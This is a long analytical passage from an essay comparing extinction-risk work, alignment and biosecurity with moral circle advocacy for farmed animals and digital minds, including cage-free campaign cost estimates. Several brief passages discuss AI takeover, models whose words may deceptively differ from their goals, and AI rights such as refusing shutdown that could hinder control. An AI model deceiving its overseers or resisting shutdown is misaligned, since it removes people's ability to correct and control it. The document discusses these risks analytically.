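Tomasik's *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, accepts, however, that such bargains give more to those with more power. A mind with no power gets nothing from a bargain unless someone with power cares about it. The first few advocates could therefore matter a great deal, even if expanding support from many people to nearly everyone does not.

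Baumann's main reply to Christiano is that altruistic values are rarely exact opposites. Nobody wants to minimise total welfare, and no movement exists to oppose anti-speciesism. Advocacy that gives people good arguments may also help them reach views they would endorse on reflection. Baumann also warns against double-counting. Someone who has already lowered a campaign's estimated benefit because of the opposition it will provoke should not subtract that opposition again as a failure to cooperate.

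Anthis similarly reported never having heard anyone say, "But I like to keep my moral circle small!" People may not object to the general principle, but applying it involves tradeoffs. A reader of Baumann's post pointed out that people who care about animals will spend less on humans. Anthis also expected more resistance to including insects, and more still to including simple computer programs.

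Christiano's objection is therefore a good reason to avoid hostile campaigns, but a weaker one to avoid moral circle work altogether. It also doesn't favor extinction risk work in particular, since people with different values could cooperate on many other things. A pessimist who accepts the case for cooperation might still think survival has negative expected value, but would not oppose efforts to prevent extinction, because nearly everyone wants humanity to survive.

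### How often wider concern would decide the outcome

Gregory Lewis, whose conditional donation had supported Anthis's 2018 essay, found it unpersuasive and explained why in a comment beneath it. Lewis thought Anthis mainly hoped that AI developers with wider moral concern would be less likely to create a dystopia full of suffering minds. Lewis worked backwards from such dystopias and found few cases in which wider concern would have prevented them.

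Making AI developers less speciesist may not be necessary for a good outcome, because developers who care little about animals could still build an AI that learns values in a way that avoids repeating their mistakes. It also isn't enough. Developers who care about every sentient being might still be selfish, unreflective or naive about cooperation, and an arms race or a technical error could ruin the outcome whatever they value. Lewis agreed that less speciesist developers would be better, other things being equal. But their speciesism would be as important as AI safety in general only under what Lewis called a doctrine of "AI immaculate conception", on which only people free from moral fault can create an AI that doesn't err in some morally important way.

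This can reverse the ranking for someone with moderate expectations. In the original example, where a bad future is worth −20, eliminating all bad futures was worth 32.4 and eliminating all extinction risk was worth 6.4. If narrow moral concern is decisive in only a tenth of the bad futures, moral circle work can gain at most 3.24. But if a bad future is worth −200, moral circle work can gain up to 8.1 even after this tenfold reduction, while extinction risk work can gain at most 1. A strong pessimist can therefore accept Lewis's full reduction and still think moral circle work has more to gain. With these inputs, the two are equal when a bad future is worth about −75.

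Only the claim about learning values relies on some process of moral correction. The other claim, that wider concern isn't enough, is if anything stronger when people reflect badly. But it also gives more reasons to expect a bad future, which lowers the value of survival. A pessimist might conclude that money is best spent on preventing arms races or making AI developers more cooperative. Some of that is AI safety work, but its value doesn't come only from preventing extinction.

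Lewis also doubted that existing animal campaigns were well suited to preventing AI dystopias. If AI developers' values are what matter, Lewis suggested, opening a petting zoo at DeepMind might do more good than abolishing factory farming. Anthis accepted the argument as valid but still preferred farm-animal campaigns, partly because farms, like the feared dystopias, contain vast numbers of sentient beings whom most of society ignores. The Sentience Institute's founders had considered focusing on digital minds but decided against it, largely because a new organisation would struggle to get people interested. Anthis also worried that directly targeting AI researchers would cause a backlash, and that it would be hard to move their views far from those of the people around them.

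Neither of them had data on how developers' attitudes affect the systems they build. Lewis concluded that moral circle work deserves a place in longtermist giving, but as "a fairly junior member of this portfolio compared to AI-safety work". The companies now publish instructions for model behaviour, and changing those instructions is a more direct way to influence an AI's values than changing society's attitudes. That weakens Lewis's complaint about poor targeting, at least for moral circle work that tries to change the instructions.

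### Alignment as a precondition

If nobody can make an AI pursue the goals its designers intend, persuading the designers to care about animals and digital minds may achieve nothing. On this argument, alignment should come first because it makes every other improvement to an AI's values possible. The argument relies only on the need for a reliable way to give an AI its intended values, so it doesn't require anyone to reflect well.

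However, a precondition isn't always the best place to spend the next dollar. Suppose a good future requires both successful alignment and good values in the people who direct the AI, and that a future lacking either is worth nothing. If alignment has a 50% chance of success and good values have a 20% chance, a good future has a 10% chance. Raising the chance of alignment by 10 percentage points brings this to 12%, while raising the chance of good values by 10 points brings it to 15%. If alignment instead has a 10% chance and good values have an 80% chance, the same improvements add 8 points and 1 point respectively. Since each condition matters only if the other is met, the better investment depends on which is less likely to be met and how much it costs to raise the chance of each.

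Alignment may also be a matter of degree. Delaney considers it plausible that an AI will take over with values that only roughly reflect its training. What developers taught it about digital minds might then matter, even though they had lost control. Anthis likewise suggested that if advanced AI arrives too soon for researchers to solve alignment, moral circle work could more easily have a partial effect than alignment research. The precondition argument is strongest if failed alignment produces goals unrelated to anything humans tried to teach.

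Another version of the argument is that people should make AI safe now and turn to values later. Anthis agreed that alignment was urgent but thought widening moral concern might be just as urgent, because values could become fixed at the same time. People today also can't make future generations promise to do the moral work in return for safe AI.

Whether a pessimist should support alignment depends largely on what an unaligned AI would do. If it would kill everyone and leave the universe empty, alignment preserves the future that the pessimist fears. If it would instead create the sentient labour force that Anthis described, both futures are populated, and alignment may be worth supporting even for someone who thinks survival has little value. It isn't obvious which of these populated futures would contain less suffering, though Anthis cited a speculative analysis by Tomasik that weakly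 suggested an aligned AI would cause more. A pessimist can therefore accept that passing on good values requires alignment and still doubt that people will choose to pass them on.

### Biosecurity without a theory of AI

Someone could reject every claim above about AI and still have reason to support biosecurity. Respirators and far-UVC lamps work whether or not machines ever become conscious or take control. They can also protect people from ordinary epidemics and from pandemics that fall far short of extinction.

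Suppose a pandemic would kill 10 million people, and better preparation lowers its probability by 0.1 percentage points. That preparation saves 10,000 lives in expectation, even if the far future counts for nothing. If the pandemic would kill all 8 billion people alive today, the same reduction saves 8 million. Neither figure depends on how wisely survivors will reflect or whether their descendants will treat digital minds well.

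The longtermist case for preventing pandemics is harder for a pessimist to accept than the one for AI alignment. A pandemic that killed everyone would prevent humans from colonising space, while an unaligned AI might still colonise space itself. Someone who gives the human future a negative expected value would therefore conclude that preventing such a pandemic makes the far future worse in expectation. But a pandemic with survivors wouldn't prevent that future, and a severe one might even make a bad future more likely by leaving them poorer and more afraid of one another.

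Moral circle advocates can reply that the benefits to people alive now don't settle which cause a longtermist should put first. If the case for biosecurity rests on those benefits, it has to be compared with everything else that helps soon, including ordinary health programmes and campaigns for farmed animals. People who give animals great weight might also count the harm survivors would do by continuing to eat them. Even so, a pessimist, like anyone else, can support protection against pandemics because it stops people from dying.

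## The case for dividing effort or combining the two

A funder who finds the arguments on both sides plausible can support both. Coefficient Giving divides its money among several "worldviews", or sets of assumptions about what matters morally and how change happens. Its *Worldview Diversification* describes four that guide its grants, which favour, respectively, measurable gains in wellbeing (often for the world's poorest people), the prevention of global catastrophes, scientific and technological progress, and moral concern for animals. Extinction risk work and farm-animal campaigns fall under different worldviews, so neither has to outrank the other to get funding. Digital minds don't clearly fit any of the four.

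### Splitting money without a common scale

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the organisation, explained the policy in *Worldview Diversification (2016)* with an example about hens. A leading malaria charity could save a year of human life for about $100. Campaigns against cages could spare 200 hens per dollar, and if each hen's life were 25% better for two years, that would equal 100 hen-years per dollar. Someone who values a hen's year as much as a person's would conclude that the campaigns do 10,000 times as much good. Someone who values the person's year 100 times as much would still prefer the campaigns by a factor of 100, while someone who thinks hens don't matter would see no benefit in them. Few people's values fall in the narrow range where the two options are about equally good.

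A funder maximising expected value would weight these answers by their probabilities. Even a 10% chance that hens count equally makes the campaigns 1,000 times as good in expectation, so the funder would give them all its money. Coefficient Giving doubts that this calculation makes sense, because people with different moral views may disagree about what kind of thing matters, in which case their estimates have no shared unit. It mostly allocates money according to how credible it finds each worldview overall. It accepts that this fails to maximise impact by any single standard, and that the philosophical position behind it is controversial.

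Karnofsky also argued for dividing money in cases where the good done under different worldviews can be measured on a common scale. He guessed that in causes such as farm animal welfare and AI risk, ten times the money would achieve only about twice as much once the best opportunities had funding. Suppose there are ten worldviews, and a tenth of the budget achieves five units of good under the best one and one unit under each of the others. An equal split achieves 9 + 5 = 14 units, while giving everything to the best achieves 2 × 5 = 10. But if the best is more than nine times as good as the others, giving it everything achieves more. Karnofsky accepted that a gap of several orders of magnitude would probably outweigh diminishing returns.

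A maximiser may therefore split money too, but would do so to make the next dollar do equal good everywhere. If new evidence showed that cage campaigns were ten times as effective as previously thought, a maximiser would give them more until this was true again. A funder who divides money by the credibility of moral views would have much less reason to change the shares, because the evidence has little bearing on whether hens matter morally.

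Karnofsky's other main argument is about fairness. People with different values, not knowing which of them would become rich, might agree that whoever did would fund everyone's favourite cause up to the point of diminishing returns. On the same guess about returns, the rich person would lose half of what they could have achieved for their own cause, and the others would gain far more than that. Nobody has made this agreement, so it binds a funder only if they already think it fair.

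These arguments support dividing the money but don't determine the shares. Karnofsky wrote in 2016 that staff had not worked out how to weigh the worldviews and hoped to make progress within a year. Coefficient Giving's current statement still gives no precise formula. The shares therefore depend on someone's judgement of how credible each worldview is, and a funder who wants to avoid a hard decision can split the money and present the split as such a judgement.

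Karnofsky didn't think diversification made sense for someone giving $100 or even $100,000 a year. That follows from diminishing returns, since a small gift can't use up the best opportunities in a field. It follows less clearly from the other main argument for diversifying, the lack of a common scale, which is as much of a problem for someone with $100 as for a billionaire.

### Turning moral uncertainty into a budget

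The *Moral Parliament Tool*, from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, is one way to calculate the shares. It represents each worldview by delegates in an imaginary parliament. The user assigns the delegates, usually in proportion to how likely they think each worldview is to be right. The tool then scores charitable projects by each worldview's values and attitude to risk. Finally, the user sets how quickly returns diminish and chooses a rule for combining the delegates' preferences.

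Suppose a donor has $1 million and a parliament of 100 delegates. Seventy of them value only extinction risk work and 30 value only moral circle work. Ignoring diminishing returns, the budget depends on the rule:

| Rule | Extinction risk work | Moral circle work |
|---|---|---|
| Each delegate spends an equal slice | $700,000 | $300,000 |
| Make the least satisfied worldview as satisfied as possible | $500,000 | $500,000 |
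| Maximise expected value, with moral circle work worth 2 per dollar if its supporters are right | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| The same, with moral circle work worth 3 | $0 | $1,000,000 |

In the last two rows, extinction risk work is worth 1 per dollar if its supporters are right, so its expected value is 0.7 × 1 = 0.7. Moral circle work has an expected value of 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 in one row and 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 in the other. Raising its value from 2 to 3 therefore moves the whole budget to moral circle work, though few people could estimate that value with confidence. The first rule, which the tool calls "Moral Marketplace", is attractive because it doesn't need this estimate, but that is also a weakness, since it would give the same answer if moral circle work were worth 3,000.

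The second rule, "Maximize Minimum", ignores how many delegates each worldview has. In *Propose a debate topic I'll run one*, an EA Forum thread, a commenter pointed out that anyone could get money from a donor who follows this rule by inventing an absurd theory with a tiny chance of being true, such as a vengeful shrimp god who demands donations. Someone in the thread also asked why a majority would agree to share anything when it could outvote everyone else, and suggested letting a randomly chosen delegate decide.

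Under that procedure, the 70 delegates have a 70% chance of controlling the whole budget and the 30 have a 30% chance. If ten times the money does only twice as much good, and this pattern holds for smaller changes too, a guaranteed 30% of the budget does about 70% as much good as the whole budget, and a guaranteed 70% does about 90% as much. Both groups would therefore prefer the proportional split to the gamble, which is a better reason for the first rule than evenness alone.

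The tool can't determine whether 70 and 30 were the right numbers. Rethink Priorities acknowledged in a funding proposal, *Moral Parliament Tool extensions for donor advising*, that some users may not know how to state their credences. Another problem, specific to this comparison, arises if the 30 delegates are pessimists who think human survival makes the far future worse. The first rule then spends $700,000 on something they consider harmful. They might prefer a budget that pays for projects both groups like.

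### Improving the futures in which humanity survives

Forethought's essay series *Better Futures* (2025) proposes an alternative to extinction risk work that is broader than moral circle advocacy. In the opening essay, *Introducing Better Futures*, William MacAskill (2025) argues that work on "Flourishing" is "in the same ballpark of priority" as work on "Surviving". He thinks flourishing is larger in scale and more neglected, but probably less tractable.

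In the series, surviving means avoiding anything that soon locks in a future of almost no value, which can include an AI takeover as well as extinction. Flourishing is how good the future is if we survive. Wider moral concern is one way to make that future better. *How to make the future better (other than by reducing extinction risk)*, MacAskill's summary of a later essay, also recommends designing AI systems that encourage people's better motives and deciding carefully what rights AI systems should have. If an AI takes over, earlier work might still lead it to treat humans well and build a better civilisation than it otherwise would.

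The argument about scale relies on good futures falling far short of the best ones. In one model, the value of the future is the product of several factors, each between zero and one. If there are five factors and society scores one half on each, the future reaches only 1/32 of its potential, even though nothing has gone disastrously wrong. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* criticises this model because no factor can be negative, so the model leaves out futures in which people spread suffering wildlife through space or ignore the interests of digital beings. Moral circle advocates fear these futures most, and including them would strengthen the case for improving the future relative to preserving it.

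MacAskill raised a common-sense reply in the *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*. It concerns a hypothetical peaceful society of happy people that never leaves the solar system and ends with the Sun in about five billion years. A strict utilitarian might say that this society wastes nearly everything, since civilisation could affect about 10^22 stars. Most people would think it achieves much more than one part in 10^22 of what is possible. If value has an upper limit, many ordinary good futures may already be close to it, which would leave less to gain from improving them. This reasoning does not apply to futures full of suffering.

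MacAskill is optimistic about tractability mainly because of a historical precedent. Work on AI takeover and engineered pathogens looked nearly hopeless when hardly any organisations were doing it, and he was sceptical too. Research and new organisations then made it tractable. This precedent is encouraging, but people forget many of the fields that never made such progress.

Andreas Mogensen, another philosopher at the symposium, worried that changes in values would not last without some form of lock-in. MacAskill replied that lock-in this century, through institutions enforced by AI or settled star systems that outsiders can't conquer, is quite a bit more likely than extinction. Mogensen guessed, without having thought about it much, that extinction is at least as likely. MacAskill conceded in *How to Make the Future Better* that the case depends on finding convincing concrete actions,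 and that nobody has vetted the essay's proposals in depth.

### A debate that didn't divide neatly

The symposium was part of the EA Forum's *Existential Choices Debate Week*, held from 17 to 23 March 2025. Users marked on a scale how much they agreed that, at the margin, reducing the chance of our extinction was better than improving the futures in which we survive. "Our" referred to all intelligent life originating on Earth, so an AI that killed every human and built its own civilisation would not count as extinction. MacAskill pointed out that this definition put most AI safety work on the "improving" side.

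Many people understood the question differently in *Discussion Thread*, run by the organiser, Toby Tremlett (2025). Owen Cotton-Barratt thought AI risk deserved the most attention and voted to disagree. William Kiely ignored the definition and voted to agree. During the week, Tremlett considered counting an AI takeover as extinction only if the AI had no moral value, but Cotton-Barratt objected that this would build a contested moral judgement into the question.

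The definition also affected estimates of the risk. Fin Moorhouse of Forethought put the chance of extinction this century at much less than 1%, partly because AI successors would count as survivors. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, put it at about 90% without a moratorium, since he expected a misaligned AI to destroy the biosphere and have no moral value.

*Best of*, the forum's round-up of the week, showed the final vote as a picture of the scale. The positions on the scale matter less than the reasons people gave, because people chose whether to vote and someone who put AI safety first could vote either way. Many who favoured preventing extinction cited tractability. Nick Laing asked for an example of work from 20 years earlier that had aimed at the far future and still mattered. Stein-Perlman was optimistic about the best research on improving the future but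 expected most of what people would actually do to be confused or doomed. On the other side, the user JackM thought digital minds were about as likely to suffer as to flourish, so survival was worth little in expectation but raising the moral status of digital minds was valuable.

Other users rejected the choice between reducing extinction risk and improving the future. *jackva's quick takes* argued that few projects fall predictably into one category, and that publicly weighing extinction against other aims might drive away allies. A contributor to the debate week thought that projects serving both aims had more leverage for improving the future than projects that only improved it.

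### Working on AI and nonhuman interests together

If safe AI will look after animals, ordinary alignment work already serves both aims. The forum debated this in March 2026, during the *AGI & Animals Debate Week*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system with roughly the full range of human mental abilities. In the discussion thread, *AGI & Animals* (2026), one participant expected an AGI aligned with human values to give good moral advice and to help with wild animal suffering, which people hardly know how to reduce. Another, Steven Rouk, saw a great deal of uncertainty and a slight majority against the claim that if AGI goes well for humans, it will go well for animals.

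People who doubt that claim have a reason to support animal-inclusive alignment. Sentient Futures helped produce the *ANIMA* benchmark and runs conferences and fellowships for people who want AI development to take account of animals and digital minds. Eleos AI concentrates on digital minds, studying whether AI systems could have welfare and how developers should respond. It interviewed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 about its welfare before the model's release in 2025. Eleos warned that a model's answers to such questions are weak evidence, partly because they change with how the interviewer frames the question.

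Animal-inclusive alignment does little to prevent extinction, because better training data about animals won't help anyone keep control of an AI. It relies on other people's alignment work for that.

Getting AI models to consider animal welfare may not reliably widen the moral circle either. Tremlett argued during the 2025 debate that a model's text is a poor guide to its goals, since the model might be deceptive or its words might not match what its training rewarded. A high score on a test of reasoning about animals therefore doesn't show that the model would protect them when managing a farm. A developer can also remove an instruction about animal welfare as easily as it added one, and is more likely to if customers dislike the results.

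Research on digital minds is more closely connected to safety, but the two aims can conflict. MacAskill notes that AI rights would affect the risk of an AI takeover as well as the welfare of any conscious AI. Fair treatment might give an AI less reason to resist its developers, but a right to own property or refuse shutdown might make the AI harder to control.

Combined work also has to do better than splitting the money. Suppose $1 million buys 10 units of progress from specialists in either field, and a funder values the units equally. Splitting the money buys 5 units in each field, so a combined project with the same budget is better only if it produces more than 10 units in total, such as 6 in each. The most promising candidates are projects in which one result serves both purposes. One example would be a reliable way to identify a model's goals, which safety researchers could use to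 detect dangerous goals and welfare researchers could use to check the model's reports about itself.

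## What a dollar buys in animal and digital-mind advocacy

The best figures on what money achieves in moral circle work come from campaigns to get laying hens out of cages. Campaigners ask a food company to promise that by a certain date it will buy eggs only from hens in barns, aviaries or other cage-free systems. If the company refuses, they may organise petitions and protests.

### How the estimates work

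Rethink Priorities' *Corporate campaigns affect 9 to 120 years of chicken life per dollar* (2019) covers the pledges that all charities won for laying hens and broilers (chickens raised for meat) between 2005 and 2018. It divides the estimated years of chicken life that the pledges will affect by the cost of the campaigns. The range is a subjective 90% confidence interval, so it reflects judgement as well as data. An "affected" year is one that a bird spends in better conditions, but the bird is still farmed and slaughtered.

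The inputs for laying hens show where the range comes from. The middle values are midpoints, except the 15-year duration, which is the estimate's own mean.

| Input | 90% range | Middle value |
|---|---|---|
| Extra hens out of cages if every company keeps its pledge | 240–390 million | 315 million |
| Share of those hens that companies really move | 48–84% | 66% |
| Years the effect lasts | 4–36 | 15 |
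| Cost of the campaigns | $36–84 million | $60 million |

The middle values give 315 million × 0.66 × 15 / $60 million, or about 52 hen-years per dollar. The duration of the effect changes this estimate most, from 14 if it lasts 4 years to 125 if it lasts 36.

The first row depends on a judgement about what the campaigns caused. Rethink Priorities subtracted 79–180 million hens that it thought would have been cage-free anyway, because of state laws and companies that already bought cage-free eggs. It credited the rest to the whole movement, so it didn't have to divide credit for a pledge among several charities that had pressed the same company.

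That credit is plausible but hard to prove. Faunalytics' *Tactics In Practice* points out that a burst of pledges doesn't show that outreach caused them. Laws may also have contributed, since the European Union banned the barest cages from 2012 and ten US states have restricted caged eggs in some way. But as recently as March 2015, a coalition backed by McDonald's and General Mills largely endorsed "enriched" cages, which are roomier. So many companies were probably heading for better cages rather than no cages before the campaigns changed their plans.

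Estimating how long a pledge makes a difference requires another judgement about causes, because its effect ends once a law or a change in demand would have produced the same result. The effect also ends if the company goes bankrupt or new managers drop the pledge. Earlier analysts chose much shorter periods. One assumed that the campaigns brought cage-free pledges forward by five years. Another estimated that a single charity, The Humane League, brought them forward by one year, assuming that other groups would have campaigned without it.

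The estimate also leaves out volunteers' time, the about $25.7 million that campaigners spent on three state ballot initiatives, and the future cost of making companies keep their pledges. Compassion in World Farming, another campaign group, reckons that winning a pledge is only half the work. If enforcement costs as much as everything spent up to 2018, the estimate falls by half.

Animal Charity Evaluators' *The Humane League*, a 2025 review of the charity that founded the Open Wing Alliance, estimates that the charity's enforcement work alone helped about 11 hens per dollar in 2024 by pressing companies to honour existing pledges. The estimate relies on guesses about how much sooner companies will comply because of the pressure, which Animal Charity Evaluators describes as very rough. A hen spends about 1.27 years in a cage, so this is roughly 14 hen-years per dollar, near the bottom of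 Rethink Priorities' range.

Counting animals can mislead, though. The same review estimates that the charity's broiler work affects 46 birds per dollar, four times as many as its hen work. But the hen work prevents an estimated 88 days of intense pain per dollar, compared with 30 for the broiler work. The ranges, 17 to 351 days for hens and 2 to 89 for broilers, are wide and overlap.

Benjamin Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, writes in *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem* (2026) that cage-free campaigning cost around $85 million over ten years and has already saved about a billion hens from cages. That works out to about 12 hens per dollar. This is close to Animal Charity Evaluators' figure, but only by coincidence, since Todd's figure covers a decade of campaigning and theirs covers a year of enforcement.

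The figure of a billion may also be premature. In *Crunch time for cage-free* (June 2025), Bollard and Buckland put the number of hens spared at well over 300 million and treated a billion as still to come. On their count, $85 million spared about 3.5 hens per dollar. They also reported that 150 million fewer American, European and British hens were in cages than a decade earlier. At 1.27 years per hen, that reduction spares about 118 million hens a year, so the total would reach a billion around 2031 unless progress speeds up. Bollard and Buckland worked for the largest funder of these campaigns, so they had no obvious reason to understate the result.

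### Broken pledges

In the summer of 2025, Sarfas (2025) reported in *Global Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment Rate Jumps to 92%* that companies had fulfilled 92% of the cage-free egg pledges due by the end of 2024. But according to Compassion in World Farming's latest tracking, reported in Foodservice Footprint's *Egg challenge not quite cracked*, companies had fulfilled only 48% of the 415 pledges due in 2025. Of the 852 pledges tracked, companies had withdrawn 50 and postponed the deadlines of 61 more.

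The most willing companies had probably chosen the earliest deadlines. Both percentages also count pledges rather than hens, so a hotel counts as much as a supermarket chain, and a company that has moved 95% of its supply is still recorded as a failure. On average, the companies that reported progress were 85% of the way toward fulfilling their pledges.

Rethink Priorities' forecast did count hens, and US data allow a rough check on it. Its inputs imply that about 22% of US hens would have been cage-free without the campaigns and about 71% would be if every company complied. The actual share in May 2025 was 45%, which is 23 of the possible 49 points above 22%, or 47%. That is in the lower part of the forecast range of 33–85%. The share has since risen to nearly half, according to a Humane League release carried by Ohlemeier (2026), *As Cage-Free Egg Supply Peaks, New Report Highlights Manufacturers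 Risking Brand Trust*. However, the forecast assumed little spending on enforcement, and charities have spent a good deal. New state laws probably also account for some of the increase.

Donors can't infer from these averages what the next dollar will do. Rethink Priorities expected future campaigns to benefit from experience but to face companies that had learned how to resist. Much of the remaining work is in Asia, where progress has been slow. *Company Perspectives On Cage-Free Egg Commitments In China* (Mukha, 2026) found that most businesses that had promised cage-free eggs there by 2025 had not delivered. *Cage-Free Egg Market Prevalence In Japan And Future Strategy* (Uehara-Cavalier, 2026) reported that cage-free eggs have 1.12% of the Japanese market, although sales in Greater Tokyo have roughly doubled in four years. The Humane League wants to spend part of any new money on pledges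 from companies with headquarters in Asia. Animal Charity Evaluators thinks the charity could use $28.7 million a year well, $4.4 million more than its projected income for 2025. So there is room for more money, but not for a budget on the scale of AI safety's.

### Changing what people eat

Animal advocates used to mostly try to persuade individuals to give up meat. Todd writes that this no longer seems to work, because the number of vegetarians and vegans has barely changed over 20 years of advocacy. On this view, most people already know the arguments but still like meat.

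Persuasion would have to be very cheap to compete. Californians ate 11.4 billion eggs in 2018, the output of 39 million hens, or about one hen per resident, so someone who gives up eggs for a year spares about one hen-year. To match the 14 hen-years per dollar implied by Animal Charity Evaluators' figure, a campaign would have to produce a year without eggs for about 7 cents. This comparison understates the benefits of persuasion, since giving up eggs prevents all the suffering of a hen's life on a farm, not just the suffering caused by the cage, and a new vegan also spares broilers and fish. But even if those benefits made each person's year ten times as valuable, the campaign could spend only about 70 cents on it.

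A flat trend is still weak evidence about the effect of persuasion, because the share might have fallen without it, and people can eat less meat without becoming vegetarians. Horta and Rozas report that the proportion of vegans has risen, which could be true even if the combined total has hardly moved. The trend also doesn't measure how persuasion helps recruit advocates. Rethink Priorities notes that many people who now work on corporate campaigns first became interested in animals through vegan outreach.

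Changing what institutions serve may do more than trying to change people's minds. University College London replaced a fried chicken counter with a plant-based one for four weeks, and Foodservice Footprint reports that the plant-based share of meals rose from 33% to 41%. The caterer avoided calling it a vegan menu. Like the egg pledges, the trial changed what an institution served and required little effort from diners. However, it was short and timed to coincide with a sustainability event, and some students who wanted fried chicken may have bought it elsewhere.

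### From a hen to the far future

Longtermists value sparing hens mainly for its long-term effects. *Cost-Effectiveness Estimations in Animal Advocacy are Very Contingent on Future Expectations*, a draft outline on the EA Forum, argues that long-term effects account for most of the expected value of animal advocacy. If so, the estimates above miss most of the benefit, which depends on whether a reform changes attitudes, whether those attitudes reach institutions or the people who design AI, and whether the resulting treatment lasts.

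There is little evidence about the first of these. A company can change its egg supplier without its customers noticing, so we can't infer from a fulfilled pledge what anyone thinks of hens. Some animal rights advocates fear that reforms do harm by making it seem fine to own and kill animals as long as they live in decent conditions. Animal Charity Evaluators thinks it more plausible that campaigns make people slightly less complacent by drawing attention to bad conditions, but calls the research on this limited. Rethink Priorities counted greater public concern among the most important possible benefits, and said that this weighting was subjective.

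The step from campaigns to institutions has a better record, at least for legislatures. California voters restricted cages in 2008. Animal Charity Evaluators says work on that law helped lead to McDonald's pledge in 2015, and that other companies followed. Rethink Priorities cites Josh Balk of the Humane Society of the United States, who thought that laws and corporate pledges reinforce each other because lawmakers and companies watch one another. A company that has already paid to change its supply also has less reason to oppose a law that makes its competitors do the same.

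But laws can be delayed or reversed. Bollard and Buckland report that Arizona postponed its ban on caged eggs by seven years and that the US agriculture secretary wanted Congress to override all state bans on selling them. The European Commission missed its own 2023 deadline for proposing an end to cages. In late 2026, Humane World for Animals was still urging the Commission to act by the end of the year (*EU delays on cage rules prolong hens’ suffering*).

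None of this evidence is about AI design. No study has traced an egg campaign to a decision at an AI company, and whether concern for hens would extend to digital minds is a separate question for psychology. Groups such as Anima International approach AI companies directly, so they don't rely on concern spreading from hens to digital minds, but the record of egg campaigns is then weak evidence of whether they will succeed.

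The data on how long the effects last cover decades at most. A cage system takes about 30 years to wear out, and equipment makers told Bollard that they had almost all stopped selling new cages in North America and Europe. That is good reason to think hens there won't soon go back into cages, but it is hardly evidence of how sentient beings will be treated in a million years. Rethink Priorities thought welfare reforms were unlikely to have a lasting effect, and wasn't sure even of its direction, since reforms might help end animal farming by making it more expensive or prolong it by making it more acceptable.

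The comparison depends heavily on untested steps, as some invented numbers show. In the original example, $1 million of moral circle work had to raise the chance of a good future by 0.00059 percentage points to match extinction risk work. At that rate, the $60 million or so spent on cage-free campaigns up to 2018 had to raise it by 0.035 points. Suppose the campaigns raised the chance of a firm social norm against cruelty to farmed animals by 5 points, such a norm has a 10% chance of shaping how advanced AI treats nonhuman beings, and this influence has a 10% chance of lasting and turning a bad future into a good one. The campaigns then raised the chance of a good future by 0.05 points, which is enough. But nobody has data that favour 10% over 2%, and if both chances are 2%, the gain is 0.002 points, about an eighteenth of what the campaigns need.

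### Attitudes or behaviour

Advocates disagree about whether to target attitudes or behaviour. The egg campaigns are the best evidence for targeting behaviour. According to The Humane League's release, 85% of American adults find it unacceptable to confine hens in cages, yet about half of the country's hens are still caged. Widespread disapproval hasn't been enough to end the practice.

Judging by egg prices, buyers' attitudes may also matter little once the rules change. In 2025, Bollard and Buckland found a Target shop in Chicago selling a dozen cage-free eggs for $4.69 and a dozen caged eggs for $2.99. In neighbouring Michigan, where shops can't sell caged eggs, Target sold cage-free ones for $2.99, so shoppers there could buy them for the price of caged eggs in Chicago, whether or not they cared about hens.

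Changing people's behaviour without changing their concern is excellent for hens, but it is a problem for the longtermist argument because the new behaviour may not extend to new kinds of beings. If cheap meat substitutes closed every factory farm, people might treat digital minds no better than they would have otherwise. This lends some support to abolitionists, who object to reforms because they want people to stop thinking of animals as property. But a change in belief won't protect digital minds either unless people act on it.

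The better target therefore depends on the aim. The evidence favours changing what companies do if the aim is to spare animals soon. A campaign meant to influence the far future has to leave behind something that later decision-makers will use, whether a widely held principle or a law that courts and companies can apply to new cases. For that purpose, a law that states why hens deserve protection would be more useful than a purchasing policy, though this is also a judgement.

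### Digital minds

Work on digital minds has no equivalent of the hens-per-dollar figures. In *Laying Some Cause-Prioritization Groundwork for Digital Minds* (2026), Noah Birnbaum thinks it is too early for numerical estimates to be informative. Birnbaum went to an Eleos AI conference on AI consciousness and welfare fairly confident that digital minds might be a top priority, and left thinking that the stakes could be enormous but that the available ways of influencing them may be weak.

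The argument that the stakes are enormous rests on how many digital minds there could be. A surprising share of the experts in Caviola and Saad's survey thought that, within ten years of the first digital mind, digital minds could together have as much welfare as a trillion people. But Birnbaum thinks the argument that the far future will contain vast numbers of digital minds is underdeveloped, given how often people rely on it.

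The main weakness is that nobody has a reliable test for consciousness in an AI system or knows what would make its life go well, so it is hard to tell which interventions help. Birnbaum also doubts that attitudes formed now will last. People may speak generously about digital minds until AI threatens their jobs, just as concern for animals tends to shrink when it becomes expensive. If incentives matter more than opinions, money would do more good spent on changing what AI companies gain or lose from treating their systems well. Birnbaum doesn't identify a proven way to do that.

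The opposing argument, familiar from the history of factory farming, is that norms are easier to set before an issue becomes expensive or partisan. Birnbaum takes this seriously but warns that early advocacy could also politicise the subject and provoke a backlash.

The field is small. Birnbaum estimates that it probably has fewer than 50 full-time workers and funding in the low millions of dollars, and expects both to grow as the subject gains status. Even fewer people, perhaps 10 to 15, may work on farmed insects, a subject much less likely to become fashionable.

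Funders can at least count what the field produces. Research yields papers, expert surveys and tests of whether a model's stated preferences are stable. At AI companies, funders can check whether a model is allowed to leave a conversation, whether the company keeps the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) after retiring it, and how the model answers questions about its own consciousness. Anthropic's models, for example, respond that they don't know whether they are conscious. In government, funders could look for official commitments, rules on AI rights or some form of representation.

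A charity could report its cost for each of these, as campaigners once did for cage-free egg pledges. There is good evidence that hens suffer less outside cages, but if a company lets its models end abusive conversations, that may spare a great many minds from distress or none at all. Until someone can say which, a donor can compare how much two digital-mind charities get done, but can't tell which does more good.

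## Whether concern for animals carries over to digital minds

If most minds in the far future are digital, a campaign for hens will do little for them unless concern for hens carries over to digital minds. Suppose a campaign raises the chance that society treats animals well by one percentage point, and that digital minds make up 95% of the future beings that matter. If none of the effect carries over to digital minds, the average being's chance of good treatment rises by 0.05 percentage points. If a tenth carries over, it rises by 0.145 points, and if all of it does, by one point. In this example, the campaign's long-term value can vary by a factor of twenty depending on how much of the effect carries over.

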